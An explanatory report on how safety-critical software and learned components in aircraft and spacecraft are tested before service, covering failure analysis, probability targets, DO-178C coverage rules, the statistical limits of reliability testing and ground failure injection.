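# Testing safety-critical software and AI in aircraft and spacecraft before operational use

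## Test phases, approving bodies and basic terms

Software controls modern aircraft and spacecraft and gives crews most of their information about the vehicle. Before a vehicle enters service, its makers, test organisations and government authorities try to find out how the software can fail, what the crew will notice when it does, and what the crew should do next. They start with paper studies, move on to simulators and test flights, and in military programmes hand the vehicle to ordinary users for a trial, and the work continues after delivery. A committee advising the US Air Force wrote in the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) that this sequence, together with long use in service, has produced a broad understanding of how aircraft systems fail and has led aircrews to trust them. Engineers now want to install components that learn their behaviour from data, and it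 is not yet known whether the same sequence can produce the same understanding of those components.

### One failure, from analysis to checklist

An aeroplane measures its airspeed with pitot tubes, small forward-facing tubes that pick up the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice blocks one, the airspeed reading may drop to zero, wander, or stick at a value that looks normal.

Engineers first look for this fault on paper. They list the ways the sensor can fail and trace the effects of each from the tube to the computer that reads it, then to the displays and the autopilot, and finally to the whole aeroplane. In the United States they usually follow guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, they assume that any single component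 will fail on any given flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Designers therefore fit several tubes. But the FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the maker can show that they are independent, so the extra tubes do little to show that the design is safe if the same ice can block them all at once.

When analysis on paper leaves the effects of a failure in doubt, the FAA asks for ground, flight or simulator tests. In a simulator, testers can feed a false airspeed to the flight computers and see whether the software rejects the reading, whether the autopilot disconnects and how long the pilots take to notice. Test pilots then check the simulator's assumptions in flight, such as how the aeroplane handles when the pilot sets a known pitch and engine power and flies without any speed reading.

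A dead screen is fairly easy to deal with, because a neighbouring screen normally takes over automatically. Unreliable airspeed is more dangerous and sometimes harder to detect quickly, according to *Degraded Flight Instrument Display*, a guidance article for flight crews. Designers therefore build systems that compare the sensors and alert the crew when the readings disagree. Where safety depends on the crew's response, the FAA wants the maker to check that the alert appears in all the relevant conditions, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If they can't, the maker has to change the task or the system.

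The checklist comes last, and US rules require it in the approved flight manual. Pilots of the T-45C, a US Navy jet trainer, learn one version from the training text *Instrument Failures and GPS/INS Failures*. When the airspeed indicator fails, they read their speed from the attitude display and the head-up display instead. They then use a table in the aircraft's manual to check the standby indicator against the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which a different sensor measures. This works because each angle corresponds to one speed in steady flight at a known weight.

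The process can fail at any stage. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty angle-of-attack sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA in 2020 to require clearer documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. This was partly why the 2024 circular replaced the one from 1988.

### What the terms mean

A *failure mode* is a way in which a component can stop doing its job. A stuck pitot reading is one failure mode, and a reading of zero is another. A *failure condition* is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA grades failure conditions in five steps, from no safety effect to catastrophic. One example is both pilots seeing the same wrong speed with no alert. Its severity depends on the phase of flight and the weather, so a blocked pitot tube may matter far more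 just after take-off than at the gate.

A *failure indication* is anything the crew or ground controllers can see, hear or feel that alerts them to a failure. The FAA accepts the shaking of the airframe before a stall as a warning, so an indication need not be a light or a message. Engineers call a failure latent if it gives no indication. A latent failure can go unnoticed for many flights until a second failure makes it dangerous. A *corrective action* is a step the crew or a machine takes to restore or preserve safety.

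*Resilience* here means the ability to continue safely, perhaps with reduced function, after a failure or an unforeseen event. The nearest phrase in civil certification is "continued safe flight and landing". The FAA explained this in the 1982 edition of its circular as controlled flight and landing, possibly using emergency procedures, but without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength.

The FAA also distinguishes *errors* from failures. An error is a mistake made by a pilot, a mechanic or a developer; it can cause a failure, but the FAA does not count it as one. This matters for software because code does not ice up or wear out. When a program misbehaves on sound hardware, the usual cause is a development mistake that went unnoticed until a particular input exposed it. The FAA accepts that testers cannot find all such mistakes in a complex system by trying every case, since nobody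 can determine all the states the system might enter. It therefore recognises disciplined methods of development and checking, which are stricter where a failure would do more harm.

*Verification* means checking whether engineers built the system to its specification, and *validation* means checking whether the specification was right. Suppose a requirement calls for an alert when two airspeed readings differ by more than a set amount. Testers verify the software by feeding it readings on either side of the limit. They validate the requirement by considering whether comparing the two readings is a good enough test. The tubes that measure airspeed can ice up together and give the same wrong reading, and software that meets the requirement would then give the crew no warning.

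Both words also have other meanings. The US Department of Defense (DoD) defines them in its operational test policy only for models and simulations, where validation means comparing the model with the real world. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back to tune a network during training, and a good score on it does not show that the requirements are right.

### Developmental, operational and follow-on test

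The US military divides its testing more sharply than civil authorities do. *Developmental test* determines whether the system meets its specification and is safe to fly. The programme office that buys the system plans this testing, and the Air Force Test Center carries out much of it for the Air Force. The centre's 412th Test Wing in California flies over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A system that fails goes back to its engineers instead of moving on to the next phase.

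*Operational test* checks whether typical users can do the real job with the system. Under the DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that binds all the services, each service has an independent test agency that reports directly to the service's chief. The agency uses trained operators, realistic combat conditions and equipment that matches what the factory will deliver, including the software version and the draft maintenance manuals. The maker's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in actual deployments. For a major programme, the results inform the decision to begin full-rate production. A system that fails goes back to developmental test.

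In *follow-on test*, which comes later, the same agencies check whether a fix has worked, or whether the system still does its job after an upgrade, a loss of performance, a new mission or a new threat. Their findings help commanders and programme managers decide whether to release the change or accept the new use. Programmes on the DoD's fastest purchasing routes are exempt from the follow-on requirement. The DoD wants follow-on testing to be "more dynamic" for systems that will keep changing, including those with AI.

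The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the agencies. Its staff choose which programmes to oversee, then monitor the tests and report on them independently. Congress created the office in 1983 to answer directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, as two legislators recalled in a letter quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026); by that September it had 45. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 within a year, though some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled. Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's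 capacity to oversee the remaining programmes. They described a risk and did not identify a fielded system with a fault that the office had missed. The Pentagon has since stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), so outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the office is missing faults.

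### Civil and space counterparts

Civil aviation and spaceflight ask similar questions but divide the work differently.

| Question | US military | Civil aviation | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it meet its specification? | Developmental test | The maker's tests and analyses for a type certificate | Qualification of the design, then acceptance of each unit |
| Can typical users do the job with it? | Operational test | No full counterpart; authorities assess crew workload, procedures and training | Rehearsals with ground controllers, then checkout in orbit |
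| Is it still sound after a change? | Follow-on test | Continued airworthiness | Trials of new software on a ground copy before upload |

For an airliner, the maker runs most of the tests, and the authority reviews the evidence, witnesses some of the tests and flies some itself. That authority is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which issues its own certification specifications, in the European Union. The authority then decides whether to grant a type certificate, which is the approval of a design. The next phase is continued airworthiness, in which the operator carries out scheduled inspections and repairs, the maker investigates faults reported from service, and the authority can order a fix across the whole fleet. A maker that wants to change an approved system has to assess the system's safety again.

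A civil authority has a narrower concern than a military tester. It assesses whether the aeroplane is safe and leaves the airline to find out whether it is useful, whereas an operational tester would be seriously concerned if a system was safe but unhelpful. For example, the FAA does not require a passenger entertainment system to work well, as long as neither its normal operation nor its failure harms anything that matters to safety.

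Unlike aircraft, most spacecraft cannot make a short trial flight and come back for repairs, so engineers rely mainly on ground tests. In *qualification*, they subject a representative unit to harsher vibration, heat and cold than they expect in flight, to prove the design. In *acceptance*, they test each unit that will fly, at gentler levels, to catch faults in workmanship. They test the software on a ground copy of the spacecraft's computers, connected to a simulation of everything else. NASA, the US civil space agency, sets the requirements for its own missions and decides whether they are ready to launch. Private launches from the United States need a licence from the FAA, which assesses the danger to the public, not whether the mission will succeed.

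### Components that learn from data

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, or obtained by trial-and-error training, instead of programming it explicitly. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. For example, an engineer might train a network on recorded flights to estimate airspeed from engine power, attitude and angle of attack, for use when ice blocks the pitot tubes that normally measure it.

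Testing depends heavily on whether the network's weights can change after training. If engineers freeze them, the network in the aircraft is the one they tested, and it gives the same answer to the same input every time, provided the rest of the software is equally repeatable. Engineers can also let the network keep learning in service, which the National Academies committee called "particularly vexing for testing" because the system under test keeps changing. For example, if the airspeed estimator kept learning from the pitot tubes while one of them slowly iced up, it might learn the error and then confirm the faulty reading.

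Aviation proposals usually involve frozen networks, mainly because an authority approves a particular design on evidence about that design, and a maker that changes the design has to show again that it is safe. If the network changed itself in flight, the evidence would no longer apply to the version on board. Engineers can still retrain a frozen network on the ground when conditions drift away from the training data, and install the result as a new version. The National Academies committee expects this cycle of retraining and re-evaluation to continue for the lifetime of the model.

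Even a frozen network is harder to examine than ordinary software. In conventional safety-critical code, engineers can trace each line to the requirement it serves and each requirement to the lines that implement it, but they cannot trace a network's individual weights this way. A requirement can set how accurate the airspeed estimate must be, but the weights are learned from training data, and the requirement cannot make up for what that data lacks. Reading the network does not reveal which combination of altitude, aircraft weight and turbulence will produce a wrong answer, so engineers have no obvious place to start their list of failure modes, the first link in the chain.

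How much of the older practice still works for AI is disputed. The FAA states on its machine learning web page, *Technical Discipline*, that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The remark follows a sentence about systems that keep improving in service, so it applies most directly to continuing learning. The National Academies committee went further in 2023, judging that test processes with a clear line between developmental and operational phases fail for AI. Its case rests largely on the need to retrain repeatedly as conditions change. That argument is persuasive for a target-recognition system whose targets change from month to month, but weaker for a frozen airspeed estimator that engineers retrain every few years. Retraining the estimator is more like an ordinary software update, except that it can alter the network's answers in places the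 engineers didn't mean to change.

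## Failure probability targets and the limits of testing against them

To judge whether they have tested an airliner enough, its makers need to know how rare each failure must be. Civil aviation authorities require failures with worse effects to be rarer. A failure condition that would kill several people may occur, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For hardware, engineers can support such a figure by calculating it from the measured failure rates of the parts. Nobody has found a comparable method for complex software, so regulators ask for evidence of how carefully the developers worked. Specialists have argued for more than thirty years about whether this evidence is enough.

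### Severity classes and their targets

The work starts early in the design with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what the aeroplane and its systems have to do, and consider what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. An airspeed display, for example, can go blank or, usually worse, show the wrong speed. Engineers also consider combined failures, since losing the airspeed and altitude displays at once may be far more serious than losing either one.

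Engineers don't need to know how a system works inside at this stage. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous near the ground. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at all. Engineers could assess a learned component in the same way, since the effect of a wrong airspeed doesn't depend on whether a neural network produced it.

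Each failure condition then goes into one of five classes. The last column of the table shows the assurance level for software that could cause the condition by itself.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | A |
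| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, an overloaded crew, or a few people badly hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

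The limit is the same in Europe. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes set it at 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour for catastrophic conditions, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company.

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure to an overall goal of less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all the aeroplane's systems together. If a large aeroplane has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. The 100 is assumed rather than counted, so the target is less precise than it looks.

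The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is also less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering the failure within 30 years. Each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically, so the overall risk is higher.

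The FAA treats the numbers as a guide. For a hazardous or catastrophic condition, a calculated figure up to three times the limit can still pass, because component failure rates are seldom precise. A figure within the limit may not be enough for approval, since the ban on catastrophic single failures applies however small the calculated probability. A manufacturer can ask the FAA to disregard a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it can't use probabilities to make that case. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error, so engineers assess the crew's part by judgement and trials.

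### Fault trees, FMEA and common causes

To work out failure probabilities, many makers follow two guides published jointly by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the European body EUROCAE. ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A, on safety analyses, both appeared in 2023. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives extra advice on passages that engineers may find unclear when they apply them. Under ARP4761A, engineers first check on paper whether a proposed layout could meet the targets, and divide each target among the parts. Once the design is complete, they repeat the analysis using the failure rates of the actual parts.

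A *fault tree* starts from one failure condition and works down to its causes. Suppose the condition is the loss of all airspeed data, and the aeroplane has two air-data channels, each with its own pitot tube and computer. Each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. Both must fail to cause the condition, so engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. For a one-hour flight, this gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If any one of several causes is enough, they use an OR gate and add the probabilities.

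The result depends on the length of the flight. Over a ten-hour flight, each channel has about a 10⁻³ chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁶. That averages 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the figure for the short flight.

Latent failures raise the figure further because they can go undetected from one flight to the next. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate them where practical. For those that remain, it normally accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could stay hidden is no more than 1 in 1,000. An air-data channel that could fail silently at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would need a check at least every ten flight hours. In the FAA's example, if the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the remaining part must fail no more than once in a million hours for the probability of both failing to stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour.

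*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from each component's failure modes up to their effects, as in the paper study of the blocked pitot tube. For software, NASA suggests in its software engineering handbook that analysts consider commands that arrive out of order, data that changes faster than the program samples it, and two values for the same reading in quick succession. NASA acknowledges that the work is slow and tedious, that it depends on how well the analyst knows the system, and that its benefit is questionable if the list of failure modes is incomplete.

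The FAA has a similar worry about hardware, where engineers typically list only the dominant failure modes. An engineer who considered only "loss of signal" would not notice that an intermittent short circuit might defeat the monitor that should detect it. Fault trees help by showing where an obscure fault could do the most damage.

Ness, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Integrated Assurance Assessment of a Reconfigurable Digital Flight Control System*, used the methods together on an automatic landing system. Their fault tree became unwieldy below the level of the circuit card, because the electronics at that level performed many more functions than they had ways to fail. They switched to FMEA for three processor modules, analysing them down to the individual chip pins. When analysis could not determine a fault's effect, they inserted the fault in a simulator. They concluded that engineers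 could accurately predict failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹. But that conclusion rested on hardware failure rates, and the study left the software to a separate test programme.

The multiplication in the fault tree also assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1% of failures strike every channel at once, perhaps because of ice or a design mistake they share. These common failures then occur at 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and swamp everything else:

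| Design | If all failures are independent | If 1% strike every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Three channels | 10⁻¹² per hour | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |

If the channels fail independently, adding a third makes total failure 10,000 times rarer, but when failures common to all channels are included, it lowers the probability of total failure by only about 1%. To reach a probability of 10⁻⁹ with channels like these, engineers would have to show that no more than 1 in 100,000 channel failures affects all of them.

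ARP4761A therefore includes three *common-cause analyses*. In a particular risks analysis, engineers identify everything that a single event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, could damage. In a zonal safety analysis, they check each compartment of the aircraft for hazards, such as a pipe that could leak onto both computers. In a common mode analysis, they look for anything that supposedly independent parts share, including power supplies, software and maintenance procedures.

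The FAA's examples of common causes include mistakes in requirements and design, for which no parts catalogue lists a rate. If every channel runs the same program, a spare channel will mishandle any input that the program mishandles.

### Why software gets an assurance level

It makes sense to speak of a software failure rate, even though software doesn't wear out as a pump does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, points out that in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect, and reliability has no meaning for it. But a flying aeroplane feeds the program an unpredictable stream of inputs, and occasionally one of them triggers a fault. To an outside observer, the program fails at random times, just as a pump does. The rate of these failures is hard to estimate, however.

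Engineers can learn a pump's failure rate by testing many pumps, or by running one under more stress than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini explained why the stress method does not work for software. A slightly different input can send a program down a completely different path, so good results at 100 and 102 knots do not guarantee a good result at 101. Software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, and engineers have no general way to make these failures appear sooner by adding stress.

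DO-178C, the main standard for civil airborne software, sets no target failure rate. Its drafters declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because they did not think the available methods gave trustworthy results, according to a passage reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. By contrast, IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial equipment, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

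In aviation, the worst failure condition the software could cause normally sets its assurance level. Engineers put hardware failure rates into the fault tree but no rate for software mistakes, and rely on disciplined development to make those mistakes rare enough. The SAE guides give some credit for independence, so if a catastrophe would require two independently developed functions to fail, the maker may be able to develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C.

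Level A describes the work that developers did on the software. Although level A and the 10⁻⁹ target both apply to catastrophic failure conditions, nobody has shown that level A software fails that rarely.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C sets objectives for each level, and developers must produce evidence that they have met each one. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

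| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B. One requires a stricter measure of test coverage, and the other concerns machine code that the compiler adds and engineers cannot trace to the source code. The levels differ more in how much of the checking must be independent.

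Developers turn the system requirements into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and then into code. They record the links between requirements and code in both directions, and link each test to its requirement. They have to explain or remove code that serves no requirement.

Testers derive tests and their expected results from the requirements, not the code. They test values on either side of a limit and abnormal inputs, such as a negative speed or a reading that has stopped updating. They then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If a part did not run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Adding a test just to run that part would raise the coverage score without showing why it was missed.

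The measure at level A is *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Consider an alert that sounds when the aeroplane is airborne (A) and either the airspeeds disagree (B) or a pitot heater has failed (C). A programmer would write this as "A and (B or C)". There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four tests are enough:

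| Test | A: airborne | B: speeds disagree | C: heater failed | Alert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds | Starting point |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent | Only A differs from test 1, so A matters |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent | Only B differs from test 1, so B matters |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds | Only C differs from test 3, so C matters |

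At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because the alert sounds in one and stays silent in the other. Both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the heater, but test 4 catches that mistake. When a decision has many conditions, MC/DC can require far fewer tests than trying every combination. With 20 independent conditions, there are more than a million combinations, but 21 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

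The four tests can still miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both". All four tests would pass, yet the alert would stay silent when the speeds disagreed and a heater had failed, which is when the crew would need it most. A careful tester working from the requirement might include that case, but MC/DC does not require it. MC/DC also cannot show that a requirement is wrong, and it is of little use for a neural network, which consists mostly of arithmetic and has few written decisions to cover.

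### How much a clean test can prove

If process evidence cannot establish a failure rate, testers could try running the finished software until it has proved itself. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To find the 95% upper bound, testers work out the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

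e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3/T

After T hours of testing without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour, because a higher rate would have given them less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. The formula doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so it applies to a neural network with fixed weights as much as to conventional code.

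Running software for 3,000 hours without a failure supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that long. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The developers would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout, since a change could introduce a new fault.

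Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could show sooner that software meets its reliability target by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the reliability that a flight control system would need if it processed ten inputs a second. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Results for the other five programs in the experiment ranged from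 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues perfectly far beyond the data, which Butler and Finelli saw no reason to expect.

Reliability becomes harder to improve as testing goes on, because testing removes the easy faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They showed the effect in the test records of a military command system. After 40 failures, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure the multiple had reached 70, so each gain in reliability took more test time than the one before.

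Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's existing belief as evidence comes in. Even with this approach, testing could not practically show that software met the target. An observer who begins with no opinion and watches a program run for T hours without failing should give it a T/(T + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

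### Ways to claim more than the test hours show

Replies to this argument mostly accept the arithmetic and add other evidence, such as the developer's record. If a company's process has always produced software that met its target, the next program will probably meet it too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next program will miss its target. The calculation also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

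Careful reviews, tests and proofs help developers find and remove faults. This makes it more likely that no dangerous fault remains, but it doesn't show how often a remaining fault would cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) therefore suggest in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good practice is better used as evidence for a "probability of perfection", meaning the probability that no such fault remains. This matters for aircraft that fly for decades, because even a tiny failure rate makes a failure more likely the longer the fleet flies, while a program with no relevant fault stays safe.

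*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to combine that kind of belief with test hours. An assessor can rarely say how likely every possible failure rate is, so the assessor states one belief that seems defensible and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. In the worst case, the other 10% belongs to a rate just above the 10⁻⁹ target, where a clean run is least likely to rule it out. After T hours without failure, the chance that the program misses the target is then at most

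0.1e^(−x) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−x)), where x = T × 10⁻⁹

This falls to 5% after about 750 million hours, which would take the 1,000 aircraft 250 years rather than 1,000 years. The assessor could instead calculate the average failure rate across all the possibilities, which is closer to how the FAA expresses its targets. Even on the worst assumptions, that average falls below 10⁻⁹ after about 39 million hours, or 13 years of the same flying. An airliner type can stay in service that long, but the evidence would come well after certification.

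These results depend heavily on the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the software is faultless. An assessor who started at 95% would need no test hours to make the first claim. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, eight faultless programs from the same process would justify a figure of 90%, but nobody can be sure that eight complex programs are faultless. A mathematical proof may give better grounds for confidence. However, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft.

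Some designers try to overcome the limit with *diverse designs*, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs fail independently, but otherwise its probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

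Butler and Finelli summarise the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Strigini still thought that diverse designs improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

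Testing cannot show whether versions of a very reliable program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. The system would then fail hundreds of times more often than if the versions failed independently, yet testers could run it for 100 years and probably never see a shared failure.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist, proposed a way to avoid assuming that two programs fail independently. In their design, one channel does the full job, and a much simpler one can take over the safety-critical part. Suppose the complex channel fails once in every 10,000 times the system has to act, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple channel contains any fault. The pair then fails at most once in a million times. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel contains a fault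 doesn't depend on which inputs make the complex one fail. Engineers still have to justify 99% confidence that the simple channel has no faults, and make sure that the two channels don't share a wrong requirement. The approach suits a backup that acts occasionally better than a system that controls the aircraft continuously.

Some software doesn't need any of these methods. Butler and Finelli found that if a program handled only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing against their ten-hour target would take about 16 months. They set this case aside because flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical for more systems. After billions of simulated hours, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks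 the outputs can detect wrong ones.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He reasoned that standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and that a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

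People have drawn opposite conclusions from the 3/T limit. Some use it to defend the aviation standard, arguing that authorities were right to certify software without a numerical failure probability because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that use of their work. They thought authorities were setting a very strict target and then accepting evidence that could not show whether the software met it. They wanted authorities to admit the uncertainty. An authority could then refuse to approve the system, or openly accept a weaker target for its first years in service, which would be a political decision about acceptable risk.

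Their criticism of the numbers is hard to answer, but it doesn't show that DO-178C produces unsafe software. To find out whether it does, researchers would need records of how well particular development methods have worked. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry was not collecting these records, and that nobody was even counting how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

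## Injecting failures on the ground

In *failure injection*, testers deliberately break part of a system, or make it appear broken, and record how the rest of the system and the crew respond. They learn much faster this way than by waiting for software to fail. They can't measure a failure rate, because they choose when each failure happens, but they can check whether the software meant to handle a failed sensor or computer does so.

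*Validation of Flight Critical Control Systems* (Belcher, McIver and Szalai, 1991) gives a NATO working group's view of why such tests are necessary. Engineers can't work out the failure rate of a whole flight control system just by combining the failure rates of its hardware, because the parts interact in complex ways and the software manages them all. The group thought that engineers needed a mixture of analysis, component tests and tests of the complete system. It found no generally accepted procedure for this, and manufacturers and their customers all worked differently.

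### From simulated computers to the parked aircraft

Engineers can inject a failure into a computer model, real flight computers on a bench, a full-size rig or the aircraft itself. As they add real equipment, they are less free to inject failures.

In a *software simulation*, the flight computer is a program, so engineers can place a fault anywhere inside it. Engineers at Bendix, a maker of flight computers, simulated a processor down to its logic gates and held single gates at 0 or 1. They ran up to 32 copies at once, one of them fault-free, and compared the outputs. Benson, Mulcare and Larsen (1987) reviewed this work in *Hardware Fault Insertion and Instrumentation System* before running their own experiments. The Bendix team had left out the input and output circuits and had used random sensor readings instead of those from a simulated flight. It had also stopped each run after eight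 computing cycles, or less than a second of flight, so it could not observe faults that take longer to appear.

In tests with *flight computers in the loop*, real flight computers run the actual flight software. A simulator calculates how the aeroplane would move and sends the computers matching sensor signals, and they send their commands back. Testers can falsify a sensor signal, cut a computer's power or interfere with the electronics directly. Benson and colleagues automated this last kind of test on a flight control computer for the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Their equipment applied 2,715 faults to the pins of the computer's chips, either holding a pin at 0 or 1 or inverting its signal. They checked whether the comparators, which compare the outputs of paired computers, detected each fault.

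The team excluded the roughly 6% of faults that could have no effect. The comparators detected 96.3% of the rest while the computer ran its basic stability and altitude-hold programs, mostly within half a second. They detected another 1.3% only when the autopilot was in a different mode, in some cases after several seconds. They never detected the remaining 2.4%. Such latent failures could build up in several channels until a rarely used calculation exposed them. A self-test program found all of them, which is a good reason to run one before each flight.

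These percentages depend on which faults the team chose. Benson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how well a stuck pin represented the ways real chips fail, and they wanted better models of intermittent faults, which are relatively common. This kind of bench test also leaves out the machinery that the computers control.

In a *full-scale rig*, or iron bird, engineers add the real actuators that move the control surfaces, and the hydraulic pumps and pipes that drive those actuators. They can jam an actuator, drain a hydraulic system or cut a cable. There is still no airflow, so a simulation has to supply the aeroplane's motion. The rig's stiff frame also doesn't bend as an airframe does.

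The *aircraft on the ground* has the real structure, wiring and electrical interference. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988), written for NASA, describes the history of the AFTI/F-16, a fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy modified to try out new digital controls. When engineers drove its actuators over a range of frequencies, they found that the control system could react to the airframe vibrating in pitch, so they added a software filter. When they fired its gun, the shaking made the three flight computers calculate different rudder commands, and after several bursts the system reported a computer failure that hadn't happened. The engineers fixed this by making the rudder respond less strongly to sideways acceleration.

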